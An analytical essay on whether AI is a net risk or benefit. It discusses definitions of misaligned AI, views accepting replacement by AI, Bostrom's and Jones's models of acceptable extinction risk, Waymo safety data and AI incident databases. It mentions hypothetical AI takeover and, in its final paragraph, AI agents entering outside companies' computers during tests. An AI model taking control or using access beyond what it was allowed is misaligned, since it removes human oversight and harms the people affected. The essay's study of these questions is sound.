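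Critch and Krueger's definitions illustrate a drawback of this approach. They call an AI *prepotent* if it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has and people could not stop it. They count a prepotent AI as *misaligned* only if humanity could not survive it. An AI that took over the world and kept everyone alive would therefore not be misaligned, whether people lived in luxury or in misery. Critch and Krueger do find the risk of losing control "highly objectionable", and they accept that a different threshold might suit work less concerned with survival. But because their threshold only separates extinction from survival, it can't be used to compare the present world with a prosperous future in which people have lost control.

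The agenda also does not judge whether AI is a net risk or a net benefit. Critch and Krueger discuss almost only risks because, they say, researchers already talk about the benefits of their work, and they do not try to show that extinction is likely. They wanted to know which problems to work on, and they could do that without weighing all the risks against all the benefits.

Critch and Krueger leave two questions open even about extinction. It is unclear whether humanity would be extinct if digital copies of human minds carried on after the last biological human had died. People might also let themselves die out when they could have prevented it, and Critch and Krueger suggest that readers who care about this should sometimes take "human extinction" to mean involuntary extinction.

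### People who would accept replacement by AI

Not everyone in the field agrees that human extinction would be bad. Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity and see this as the natural next step in evolution (openparliament.ca).

Journalists have begun to call this view *AI successionism*. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI by reward), as saying that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, has reportedly called efforts to protect human consciousness from AI "speciesist", meaning that they favour our species merely because it is ours.

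There is a serious argument for this view. If experience, understanding and affection are what make a life valuable, a being doesn't have to be human to have a valuable life. If AIs could have these things more fully than people do, a universe of such AIs would contain more of what matters. Preferring a universe with less of it because its inhabitants are human would then look like prejudice. A defender can add that every generation gives way to a different one. Sutton also accepted extinction only conditionally, saying it would be OK "if it was really true that we were holding the universe back".

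Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, attacked the view in *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026). His main target is *total utilitarianism*, the theory that people should maximize total pleasure minus suffering, counting all sentient beings impartially. If AIs became sentient and got far more pleasure than humans from the same resources, this total would be greatest if AIs received nearly everything. Hendrycks cites a paper in which the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discuss such "super-beneficiaries" and a compromise that would give them 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%.

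Hendrycks separately discusses the accelerationists, who want to maximize intelligence and energy use, and accuses them of believing that might makes right. He thinks utilitarians are the greater danger because their reasons sound kind and more people in AI companies share them. He cites Critch's estimates that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior, and about 5% because they expect it to be fitter for survival. Hendrycks reports no survey behind these estimates. His other evidence of utilitarian influence is mostly friendships, marriages and links to the effective altruism movement, and we can infer little from these about what anyone would decide.

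Hendrycks grants that perhaps none of these people would endorse extinction, but he fears they would risk it if guaranteeing human survival meant giving up an enormous amount of AI happiness. He instead recommends Eigenism, a theory in which a person's concern for others depends on how closely they are connected.

Readers replied in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. One pointed out that a utilitarian may want humans to survive and stay in control, because AIs might feel nothing, or might suffer. The same reader complained that Hendrycks considers impartiality wrong because its conclusion is unwelcome, and remarked that slave owners would have found its conclusions unwelcome too. Another objected that Eigenism seems to justify favouring one's own sex or race.

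The complaint about method is only partly right. People may reject a moral theory that gets a clear case wrong, just as they may reject a definition of good or bad that does so, and most people would count human extinction as a clear case. But the example of slavery shows that what people take for a clear case may be a prejudice in their own favour. Hendrycks therefore needs a further reason to trust the judgement about extinction, and the essay gives little beyond the fact that most people share it.

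The four-outcome example described extinction in too little detail. Every human might die and leave behind machines that pursue something worthless, or AIs with rich and happy lives might replace humans. *Response to nostalgebraist*, a post by a self-described "doomer", grants that a future without humans could be full of love and beauty, but holds that it would be bad if the AIs had nothing like friendship or compassion. The post separately objects that people alive now do not want AIs to murder them.

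If we add a standard that weighs AI welfare equally with human welfare, extinction with happy successors may rank above the present world, and perhaps above prosperity with control. The other standards still rank it last, so those comparisons are no longer settled. Extinction followed by nothing of value still ranks at the bottom, because a utilitarian gains nothing from it and it does not meet Sutton's condition. One forum commenter argues that anyone who wants a flourishing AI successor still has to solve the alignment problem, because a misaligned AI would pursue arbitrary goals. Another doubts this and suggests that such an AI might still do very well for itself.

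Torres (2026) notes in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* that many people in Silicon Valley reject replacement by independent AIs but hope to become digital beings themselves. Some of them expect ordinary humans to live on alongside them, which Torres, a critic of the whole project, finds implausible. Whether their success would count as extinction depends on the question about digital minds that Critch and Krueger left open. So the agreement that extinction is bad covers fewer outcomes than it seems to, but it still covers the one most people fear, that AI will kill everyone for the sake of something worthless.

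### When a sharper definition would not help

A defender of the definition-first claim could say that we need a better definition of the good to rank prosperity without control against the present world. Some philosophers would reply that even a perfect definition might not rank the two.

Two values are *incommensurable* if no common unit measures both. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues in *Hard Choices* that two values can be incommensurable and still comparable. No unit measures both a slice of apple pie and a lifetime's achievement, yet the achievement clearly adds more to a person's well-being.

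Chang's own proposal starts from harder cases. Suppose you taste a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie and find neither tastier than the other. You then add whipped cream to the pie, which makes it tastier, but you still don't find it tastier than the sorbet. The plain pie and the sorbet cannot have been equally tasty, because any improvement to one of two equal things makes it the better one. So the plain pie is neither tastier than the sorbet, nor less tasty, nor equally tasty. Chang calls this the small improvement argument.

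The same test applies to the open comparison between prosperity without control and the present world. Someone who cannot say which is better probably still couldn't if everyone in the prosperous world gained one more year of healthy life. If so, they did not think the two worlds exactly equal, because the extra year would then have made the prosperous world better.

Chang concludes that two things can compare in a fourth way, which she calls being *on a par*. They differ in value by some amount, but neither is better. This tends to happen when two things are very different in kind but roughly alike in overall value, as with careers in law and philosophy.

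The person may instead hesitate because they don't know which world is better. Chang rules this out for desserts, because people are the authorities on what tastes good to them, but nobody has that authority on which future is better for humanity. She replies that people can be practically certain that neither of two options is better, and that practical certainty is enough. She also accepts that higher stakes make such certainty harder to reach, which weakens her reply in the case of AI.

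Another possibility is that "better" is vague. *Heaps and Chains* (Elson 2014) makes a similar objection to a different argument for parity. That argument starts with an option that is clearly worse than its rival, and therefore comparable with it, then improves it in small steps until the choice becomes hard. If no small step can turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, the hard pair must be comparable too. Elson replies that "comparable" is vague, so the reasoning resembles the old puzzle in which removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap. The objection matters because the small improvement argument alone cannot show that the options are on a par, since they might not be comparable at all.

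These explanations affect the definition-first claim differently. If people don't know which world is better, a rigorous definition might help them find out. If "better" is vague, a sharper definition will produce a ranking, but an equally reasonable one may produce the opposite ranking, and we would have to choose between them by stipulation. If the worlds are on a par or incomparable, even a complete and correct definition will rank neither above the other.

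People can rank mixed outcomes without a rigorous definition when every standard that survives scrutiny ranks them the same way, so the premise that they always need one is too strong. Where the standards conflict, even a definition may not settle the ranking. The premise still applies to comparisons that are unsettled only because people have not said what they value or how much. A net verdict probably involves many of these, since it has to weigh gambles as well as rank outcomes.

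*Incommensurability and Intransitivity in Longtermism*, a forum post, applies parity to the distant future and suggests that if far-off and near-term goods are on a par, a tiny chance of an astronomical benefit need not outweigh the good people can do now. That goes further than Chang's argument allows, because a large enough difference in amount can make one option better. A bowl of sorbet may be on a par with a slice of pie, but a thimbleful of sorbet is worse than a generous slice. Similarly, someone who finds prosperity without control on a par with the present world can still ask how much more prosperity, or how much less loss of control, would make them prefer it.

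## How the choice of standard changes the answer

In the hypothetical gamble between extinction and prosperity with control, the answer depended on the standard when the risk of extinction was between 10% and 40%. Nick Bostrom and the Stanford economist Charles Jones have calculated similar limits from figures on how long people live and how much they value their lives. Bostrom counts years of life, while Jones counts the satisfaction people get from what they consume. Neither tries to predict whether AI will cause a catastrophe, so readers need their own estimate of the risk to work out whether it would be worth taking.

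Anyone who makes such a calculation has to decide whose lives count. A *person-affecting standard* counts only the interests of people who already exist, while an *impersonal standard* also counts those of everyone who might exist in future. The choice matters a great deal when extinction is a possible outcome.

### Years of life for people now alive

Bostrom adopts a person-affecting standard and starts with a choice between launching superintelligence today and never launching it. He assumes that without superintelligence, people now alive have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, new medicine holds everyone's yearly chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, and average remaining life becomes 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With *x* for the probability of failure, launching raises life expectancy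 if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, that is, if *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

The general condition also allows for changes in how good life is. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch. When a death rate stays constant, average remaining life is 1 divided by that rate, so *m*₀ is 1/40 and *m*₁ is 1/1,400. Let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be positive numbers for the quality of a year of life before and after the launch. Never launching then yields *q*₀/*m*₀ quality-adjusted years per person, and launching yields (1 − *x*) × *q*₁/*m*₁. Launching comes out ahead if

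*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁)/(*q*₁ × *m*₀).

If life is equally good before and after, this gives 97% again. If success added only 20 years, *m*₁ would be 1/60 and the limit would fall to 1 − 40/60, about 33%. If life during those 60 years were also twice as good as it is now, the limit would rise to 67%.

In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom said he chose the figure of 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high. With 400 years instead, the limit would still be 90%. The limit is so high mainly because people have so few years left to live in the baseline.

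### What changes when people can wait

Bostrom's next model allows for postponement, the course that Yudkowsky and Soares favour. People choose the launch date, while safety work lowers the risk by a fixed fraction each year. If the risk today is *p*₀ and it falls at a continuous rate *r*, the risk after *t* years is *p*₀e^(−*rt*). A fall of 10% a year corresponds to an *r* of about 0.105. Expected remaining life is then

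*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))/*m*₁.

The first term counts the years people live while they wait. The second counts the years after the launch, multiplied by the chance of surviving both the wait and the launch. Setting the derivative to zero shows that people should launch when the risk has fallen to

*p*\* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*),

or at once if it is already lower. When the risk falls by 10% a year, *p*\* is about 19%. At that level, another year of safety work lowers the risk by roughly two percentage points. But one person in 40 dies during the year, and about four-fifths of those people would have survived a launch, so waiting costs about two percentage points as well.

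The option of waiting thus lowers the limit for launching today from 97% to 19% under the same standard and assumed lifespans. The formula gives 97% when *r* is zero, meaning that waiting makes nobody safer. The next table applies the formula to other rates of progress.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch at once if the risk is below | Best wait if the risk is 20% | Best wait if the risk is 50% | Best wait if the risk is 95% |
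|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years where this one has 31. A commenter who recalculated it found the error.)

Rapid progress shortens the wait because the work is soon done. Very slow progress also favours an early launch, because people would die waiting for small improvements. The wait is longest when the starting risk is high and progress is moderate.

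These results hardly depend on how good life would be after a successful launch. Even if it were infinitely good, the limit at 10% progress would rise only from 18.6% to 19.2%, because waiting delays that life rather than ruling it out, though some people will die before it arrives. In the choice between launching now and never launching, by contrast, the argument depended almost entirely on how good that life would be.

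Bostrom also considers people who value each year of life 3% less than the year before it. For them, the limit at 10% progress drops to about 15%, since most of the 1,400 years lie far in the future. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the limit rises to about 25%, because impatient people want the better life soon. He also allows for people who value an extra decade more when they have 30 years left than when they have 1,390. Such people should wait somewhat longer. Few of us, for example, would accept a coin flip between doubling our remaining years and dying immediately.

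The most important refinement concerns when to wait. Bostrom supposes that safety researchers make moderate progress until someone builds a system capable of AGI, then very rapid progress for some weeks or months while they study that system, and then slower and slower progress. On that assumption, it is often better to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it widely, a policy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In a further version, researchers test the system as they go, and the launch date depends on the results. These conclusions depend on the burst of progress, which Bostrom considers plausible but does not measure. Without it, there is much less reason to reach AGI quickly.

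### Counting people who might live later

In an earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) used an impersonal standard and reached a very different conclusion about timing. He observes that an advanced civilization spread across the accessible universe could support an enormous number of happy people, so every year of delay means that a huge number of possible people never live. Yet he tells utilitarians to maximize the probability that this future eventually arrives, rather than how soon it arrives.

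Suppose a good future would last a billion years and each year would be worth the same. A ten-year delay would lose one part in 100 million of that future's value, while an existential catastrophe would lose all of it. The delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by at least about one part in 100 million, which is a millionth of a percentage point.

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, estimates the value of a reduction of exactly that size. He puts the expected loss from an existential catastrophe at more than 10¹⁶ human lives, even if nobody ever settles in space or runs minds as software. One hundred-millionth of that is 100 million lives. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, quotes this passage at the start of a series arguing that such estimates are inflated. But the conclusion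 about delay can hold even if the estimates are much smaller. If the good future lasted only 10,000 years, lowering the risk by a tenth of a percentage point would still make up for a ten-year delay.

A more serious limit on delay is that a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or something else might destroy civilization in the meantime. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs this danger against the benefits of further safety work. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity to accept, and adds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept larger risks.

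Adapting Bostrom's 2026 formula shows why. An impersonal standard gives individual deaths during the wait very little weight, because other people take the place of those who die. The main danger of waiting is then that something other than AI ends civilization, which has a yearly chance *s*. If a successful launch would remove that danger, the best time to launch is when the risk from AI has fallen to *s*/(*s* + *r*). Assume that *s* is 0.1% and that safety work again lowers the risk from AI by 10% a year. The launch threshold is then about 0.9%, compared with 19% under a standard that counts only people now alive. Starting from a risk of 20%, the best wait is 29 years instead of eight months. If *s* were 1%, it would be about eight years.

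The two standards can therefore lead to the same answer about whether to build superintelligence but different answers about when. Someone with an impersonal standard may very much want it built, since never building it could deprive humanity of most of its potential. But a delay of a few decades matters little by that standard, because humanity's future could be so long. It matters much more by a standard based on the interests of people now alive, many of whom don't have a few decades left.

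### Counting what people consume

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, sets longer lives aside at first and asks how much risk people should accept to get richer. In his simplest model, society can run a powerful AI for as long as it likes. While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at a rate *g*, and there is a yearly risk *δ* that everyone dies. After *T* years, consumption has risen from *c*₀ to *c*₀e^(*gT*), and humanity's probability of survival is e^(−*δT*).

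Let *u*(*c*) be the satisfaction, or utility, a person gets from consuming *c* in a year, with death counting as zero. Running the AI a little longer brings a chance *δ* of losing *u*(*c*). It also raises consumption by a fraction *g*, which is worth *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*), where *u*′(*c*) is the utility of one more unit of consumption. Society should stop when the loss equals the gain:

*v*(*c*) = *g*/*δ*, where *v*(*c*) = *u*(*c*)/(*c* × *u*′(*c*)).

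Here *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Economists infer it from what people pay to reduce their chance of dying. Jones puts a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and average consumption at about $40,000 a year, so *v* is roughly 6 today. *v* rises as people get richer, because an extra year of comfortable life becomes more valuable to them while each extra purchase matters less.

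How fast *v* rises depends on a *risk-aversion coefficient*, *γ*, which measures how quickly the satisfaction from extra consumption falls as people consume more. If *γ* is 1, utility is logarithmic, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. If *γ* is 2 or more, satisfaction has a ceiling, however much people consume.

Jones supposes that AI raises growth to 10% a year, about five times the long-run American rate. If the yearly risk is 1%, *g*/*δ* is 10, so society should run the AI until *v* has risen from 6 to 10. If we set today's consumption at 1, we can work out when that happens.

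- With log utility, *v* is 6 + ln *c*. It reaches 10 when ln *c* is 4, which means that consumption has risen 55-fold. At 10% growth this takes 40 years, and the total risk of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%.
- With a coefficient of 2, *v* is 7*c* − 1. It reaches 10 when *c* is 11/7, a rise of 57%. This takes four and a half years, and the total risk is 4%.

With a coefficient of 3, the AI runs for 2.4 years at a total risk of about 2%. People who agree on all the facts may therefore want to run the same AI for 40 years or for only 2.4, depending on how much they value getting richer.

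If the yearly risk is 2%, *g*/*δ* is 5. Since *v* is 6, society should never switch the AI on, whether the coefficient is 1, 2 or 3. People with different coefficients agree on this whenever the yearly risk is above 10%/6, or about 1.7%. Below that, they agree that some use of AI is worthwhile but disagree on how much. Jones calls his two risk figures "completely made up", so the model is useful for showing what the answer depends on, but it cannot settle whether to stop AI today.

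The model also assumes that incomes don't grow unless the AI is running. In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Houlden (2024) adds ordinary growth of 2% a year. People then have less to gain from AI, and in the case that changes most, the best length of time to run it falls from 37 years to 15. Houlden also considers a six-month pause that makes AI 5% or 10% less risky. In most cases, the pause does slightly more harm than good because it delays the gains. It helps only when the benefit of extra consumption declines slowly as people consume more, and either the pause cuts the risk by 10% or people care enough about the future.

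### Why longer lives change the cautious result

In Jones's second model, society makes a single choice instead of deciding how long to run AI. It either adopts AI permanently, with a one-time chance that everyone dies immediately, or never adopts it. The 33% and 4% above accumulate year by year, so this model's figures aren't comparable with them.

With a coefficient of 2, utility is 7 − 1/*c*. It is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so infinite wealth would make life only one-sixth better. If incomes would otherwise stand still, nobody with this utility function should accept a chance of extinction above one in seven, even for infinite wealth. Jones assumes that incomes would grow by 2% a year without AI, which reduces the gain from AI and halves the limit to 7%.

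Longer life has no such ceiling in his model. A second century of life is worth as much as the first, apart from a small discount because it comes later. Suppose AI halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, raising life expectancy from 100 years to 200. With an effective discount rate of 1%, a life is worth 1/(0.01 + 0.01), or 50 good years, without AI and 1/(0.01 + 0.005), or about 67, with it. Someone who cared only about this gain would accept a risk of up to 1 − 50/67, or 25%. Jones says that deaths from disease and deaths from AI are "in the same units", so a large enough cut in the first can make up for a risk of the second.

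Bostrom and Jones thus disagree less than their headline figures suggest. Jones reaches his cautious result by treating AI only as a source of wealth. When he also treats it as a source of medical advances, his result is closer to Bostrom's.

In Jones's model, putting more weight on future generations can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. If AI brings infinite wealth but no medical progress, a lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7% to 3% for someone with a coefficient of 2, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. This is because Jones adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives, and if the birth rate stays the same, fewer deaths make the population grow faster from then on. An impersonal standard therefore doesn't always favour caution. It does in Bostrom's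 early work because people there can still have the great future later, whereas in Jones's model people who decline the gamble never get that future.

### Where people with different standards would agree

In a 2025 lecture, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones summarized his results for the one-time gamble. We can set them beside Bostrom's limits for launching now or never. (The 2023 paper gives a slightly higher limit for a coefficient of 2, namely 4.9%.)

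| What counts | What success brings | Highest acceptable one-time risk |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life (Bostrom) | 1,400 years left instead of 40 | 97% |
| Years of life (Bostrom) | 60 years left instead of 40 | 33% |
| Consumption, log utility (Jones) | 10% growth | 33% |
| Consumption, coefficient of 2 or 3 (Jones) | 10% growth | 2% or less |
| Consumption and length of life, coefficient of 3 (Jones) | 10% growth and half the death rate | 25% |

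If the choice really were now or never, people in every row would go ahead at a risk well below 2%, and nobody would go ahead at a risk above 97%. They disagree over the wide range in between. Jones's slides cite a survey in which the median expert put the risk at 5%, which falls within that range, though it is unclear how much such surveys can tell us.

However, much of the disagreement is about what AI can do rather than about values. The last two rows use the same attitude to wealth, and the limit rises from about 2% to 25% only because the last row is calculated on the assumption that AI will halve the death rate. People who disagree about whether to accept a 5% risk might do better to argue about what AI can do for medicine than about what makes a life go well.

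Allowing people to wait narrows the range of disagreement. On the assumptions made earlier, if safety work lowers the risk by 10% a year, those who count only people now alive should favour launching at once if the risk is below 19%, while those with an impersonal standard should do so only if it is below about 0.9%. Above 19%, both groups would wait, though for different lengths of time. Someone who puts the risk at 95%, which is not far from the view of Yudkowsky and Soares, should favour a delay of 15 years even if they give future generations no weight.

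At a 5% risk, the two groups still disagree, with one launching today and the other in 16 years. But if safety work could halve the risk every year, the first group's limit would drop to 3.4%, so they would wait too. Whether the choice of standard matters can therefore depend on how fast safety improves.

People with either standard also have reason to spend far more on safety. Americans typically behave as if avoiding a 1% chance of death were worth about $100,000, which is more than a year's economic output per person. Jones calculates that this amount, spread over two decades, would justify spending 5% of national income a year to remove a 1% risk from AI. He then ran ten million simulations that varied the size of the risk and how well spending reduces it, and gave no value to future generations. The best level of spending averaged about 8% of national income, although it was zero in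 a third of the simulations because the risk was too small or spending did too little to reduce it. When he gave some weight to a future generation of the same size, the average rose to 18%.

### Who gains, who dies and who is missing

Critics of both models have objected that an average hides who gets what. A commenter on Bostrom's post suggested that perhaps only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires would live longer. In that case, average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours, and launching would be worthwhile only if the risk were below about one in 80,000. A less extreme case is more troubling. If life expectancy rose to 1,400 years for one person in ten and stayed at 40 for everyone else, the average would be 176 years. The formula would then favour launching at any risk of death below about 77%, even though nine-tenths of humanity would gain nothing for taking that risk.

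Bostrom argues that people who are old, ill or poor should usually prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. He also argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would bring the best launch date forward. Jones similarly expects poor people to accept larger gambles for higher living standards. But both arguments hold only if the benefits reach these people, which depends on politics as well as medicine.

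Another commenter pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom says that his probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. If so, the formula gives the same value to a 97% chance that everyone dies and a plan to kill 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would call the plan monstrous, but it is the better of the two by an impersonal standard because the survivors could rebuild. Jones notes that his own model has the same symmetry, and says that treating extinction as worse than the same number of separate deaths could lead to more cautious limits.

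Bostrom replied that he had meant to show only that launching would raise life expectancy under the stated assumptions, not that a 97% risk was acceptable. He added that killing people by lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers are the same. That is a reasonable defence of the calculation, but in making it he concedes that life expectancy alone isn't enough to judge whether a risk is acceptable.

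Other commenters objected that Bostrom treats death as the worst outcome, when an AI that is badly aligned, or controlled by a powerful few, might leave many people in permanent servitude. We can add this to the now-or-never model by giving failure a negative value. If failure were as bad as 1,400 years of life are good, the highest acceptable risk of failure would fall from 97% to about 49%.

The models may also exaggerate how much people need superintelligence to live longer. Bostrom grants that effective anti-ageing medicine developed without it would justify waiting much longer for superintelligence. He estimates that if such medicine were about to cut age-related decline by 90%, waiting 50 years would lead to no more deaths than waiting less than ten years does now. One reader objected that he models the pace of safety work in great detail but never estimates how likely such medicine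 is.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects to the standard itself. Bostrom leaves out future people, whom his earlier work put first, and he measures the welfare of present people instead of asking what they want. Häggström cares about future generations and points out that this preference has no place in the model, even though he is alive now. He expects that most people, if asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would find the question absurd and would not accept even 1%. He gives no survey to support this guess. (He also wants most of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, but that is a demand about who decides.)

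Jan Kulveit made a similar point in the forum discussion, saying that people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and that some want to live in a world they can understand. Bostrom answered that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one, and that AI might help people understand the world better. He agreed that a wish for the world not to end would need a separate analysis.

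Readers disagreed about how strong that wish is. One argued that people mostly care about those already alive, citing falling birth rates, the slow response to climate change and a survey in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked about it directly. Another replied that governments make rules for nuclear waste that must hold for centuries. The model gives future people no weight at all, and neither kind of evidence supports that. A parent who cares more about one living child than about a thousand unborn descendants may still care a good deal about the descendants.

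A commenter also asked what would have happened if earlier generations had reasoned this way. The now-or-never formula implies that people with 40 years left to live should accept a 97% chance of human extinction in exchange for a 3% chance of living 1,400 years. If our ancestors had been offered that gamble and taken it, we would almost certainly not exist.

Bostrom says he would not defend the person-affecting standard as the correct one. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, and that if ethics is complicated, we may have to "isolate and analyze one element at a time". Philosophers often work this way, and he states that his paper leaves the impersonal standard for later. Critics reply that he doesn't always write as if he were describing only one element. In the paper's conclusion, he calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence, without adding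 that this holds only if future people don't count.

How much we can learn from studying one element alone depends on whether the result holds when the others are added back. A reader tested this by rerunning the model with a starting risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year. People who care only about themselves would do best to launch in eight months, which would give them an average of 1,120 more years of life. If they were willing to give up a tenth of those years for all future generations, they would wait 11 years.

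## Measuring the harms and benefits that have already occurred

We can ask whether AI has done more good than harm so far without estimating the chance of extinction. Researchers have come closest to an answer for driverless taxis.

### Driverless taxis

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. According to Waymo's own analysis, they had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, while human drivers in the same areas would have had 3.77. Over the full distance, that is about 841 fewer crashes, a reduction of 82%. Crashes that killed or seriously injured someone were 95% less frequent.

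The calculation is possible because people on all sides of this debate agree that injuries are bad, human drivers provide a baseline, and Waymo knows how far its cars have driven. The mileage matters because Waymo's fleet is growing, so its cars could have more crashes each year even while becoming safer per mile.

Estimating the human crash rate for comparison takes the most work. Companies must tell the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) about any crash in which someone claims an injury, but ordinary drivers don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo adjusts the human rate upward. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%. Waymo also excludes freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since dense parts of a city have more crashes.

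A company's finding that its own product is safe needs an outside check. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) carried one out for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. They read the description of each crash the companies had reported and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it. Their result for injury crashes is almost the same as Waymo's.

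| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, up to June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 |
| Human injury crashes per million miles | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Waymo injury crashes per million miles | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Reduction | 82% | 81% |
| Injury crashes avoided per million miles | 3.1 | 1.2 |

The two analyses agree on the percentage reduction in injury crashes, but their estimates of the number avoided differ by a factor of more than two. They cover different periods and cities, and Teoh and colleagues count fewer crashes for both Waymo and human drivers. They don't adjust the police figures upwards, they take the average for a whole urban area, and they leave out minor incidents that Waymo had to report. These choices lower both crash rates, so the ratio between them hardly changes, which is good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile.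 But weighing the avoided injuries against something else, such as the income that taxi drivers lose, requires knowing how many crashes were avoided.

The outside check is also not completely independent. No national rule requires companies to publish their mileage, so Teoh and colleagues had to use the figures that Waymo chose to release.

### What a crash rate leaves out

Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied, but that is too few miles to learn much about deaths. Human drivers in the same places had about one fatal crash per 45 million miles, so a fleet with the same rate would still have had a one-in-three chance of having none.

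Some of the reduction in injuries comes from empty cars, which have no passengers to hurt. In 31 of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues judged worth reporting to the police, the Waymo was empty. This is a benefit if the empty car replaces an occupied one, but not if it adds to traffic, and Teoh and colleagues warn that added traffic could shrink or even reverse the gain. Based on Waymo's figures, its cars would have to drive more than five and a half miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before injury crashes increased. That margin is less reassuring if many passengers would otherwise have walked or taken a train, because those trips replace no driving.

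Other dangers never cause a crash. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Neither incident caused a collision or injury, but California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from driverless freeway trips and called the trips an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). The injury figures could not have revealed this problem because they exclude freeways. Even if they had included freeways, a regulator relying on them could not have acted until somebody was hurt.

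Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that Waymo's cars and software keep changing, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles that earlier versions drove. Chatbots are hard to assess for the same reason, since their makers replace them every few months.

The baseline is also open to question, because the human average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo agrees that a comparison with sober drivers would be valuable but says it is hard to make, because nobody has good figures for how many miles drunk people drive. The ordinary average is the right baseline for measuring how robotaxis have affected road injuries so far, but not for a city deciding whether to license more robotaxis, run more buses or enforce its drink-driving laws.

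### Incidents without a denominator

For most harms from AI, there is no record of use comparable to miles driven. Researchers have lists of incidents instead, and even a list that companies must fill in by law needs a lot of data cleaning.

Teoh and colleagues began with 1,692 records that companies had sent to NHTSA about highly automated vehicles between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded events that were hardly crashes, such as a parking gate's arm coming down on a car, and incidents that happened off public roads or while a person was driving. Of the remaining 736, only 159 seemed serious enough for an ordinary driver to report. Waymo's vehicles had 89 of these, Cruise's had 50, and Zoox's had 10.

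Only Waymo publishes its mileage, so these figures can't be used to rank the companies or to conclude that Waymo is the most dangerous. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that it is impossible to know how common crashes are for the other companies.

The databases that cover AI in general rely on less rigorous sources. The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article. Editors decide whether it describes an event in which an AI system allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. They group all reports of the same event under one number and record details such as who built the system, who used it and who was harmed.

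The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, has automated much of this work. Its monitor searches the world's news for AI incidents, groups articles that seem to describe the same event, and sorts the events by industry, severity and type of harm. The OECD distinguishes an *incident*, in which AI led to harm, from a *hazard*, in which it plausibly could have done so. When an AI agent enters an outside company's computers during a test, as several did in 2026, the event might be either, depending on whether the company suffered any damage.

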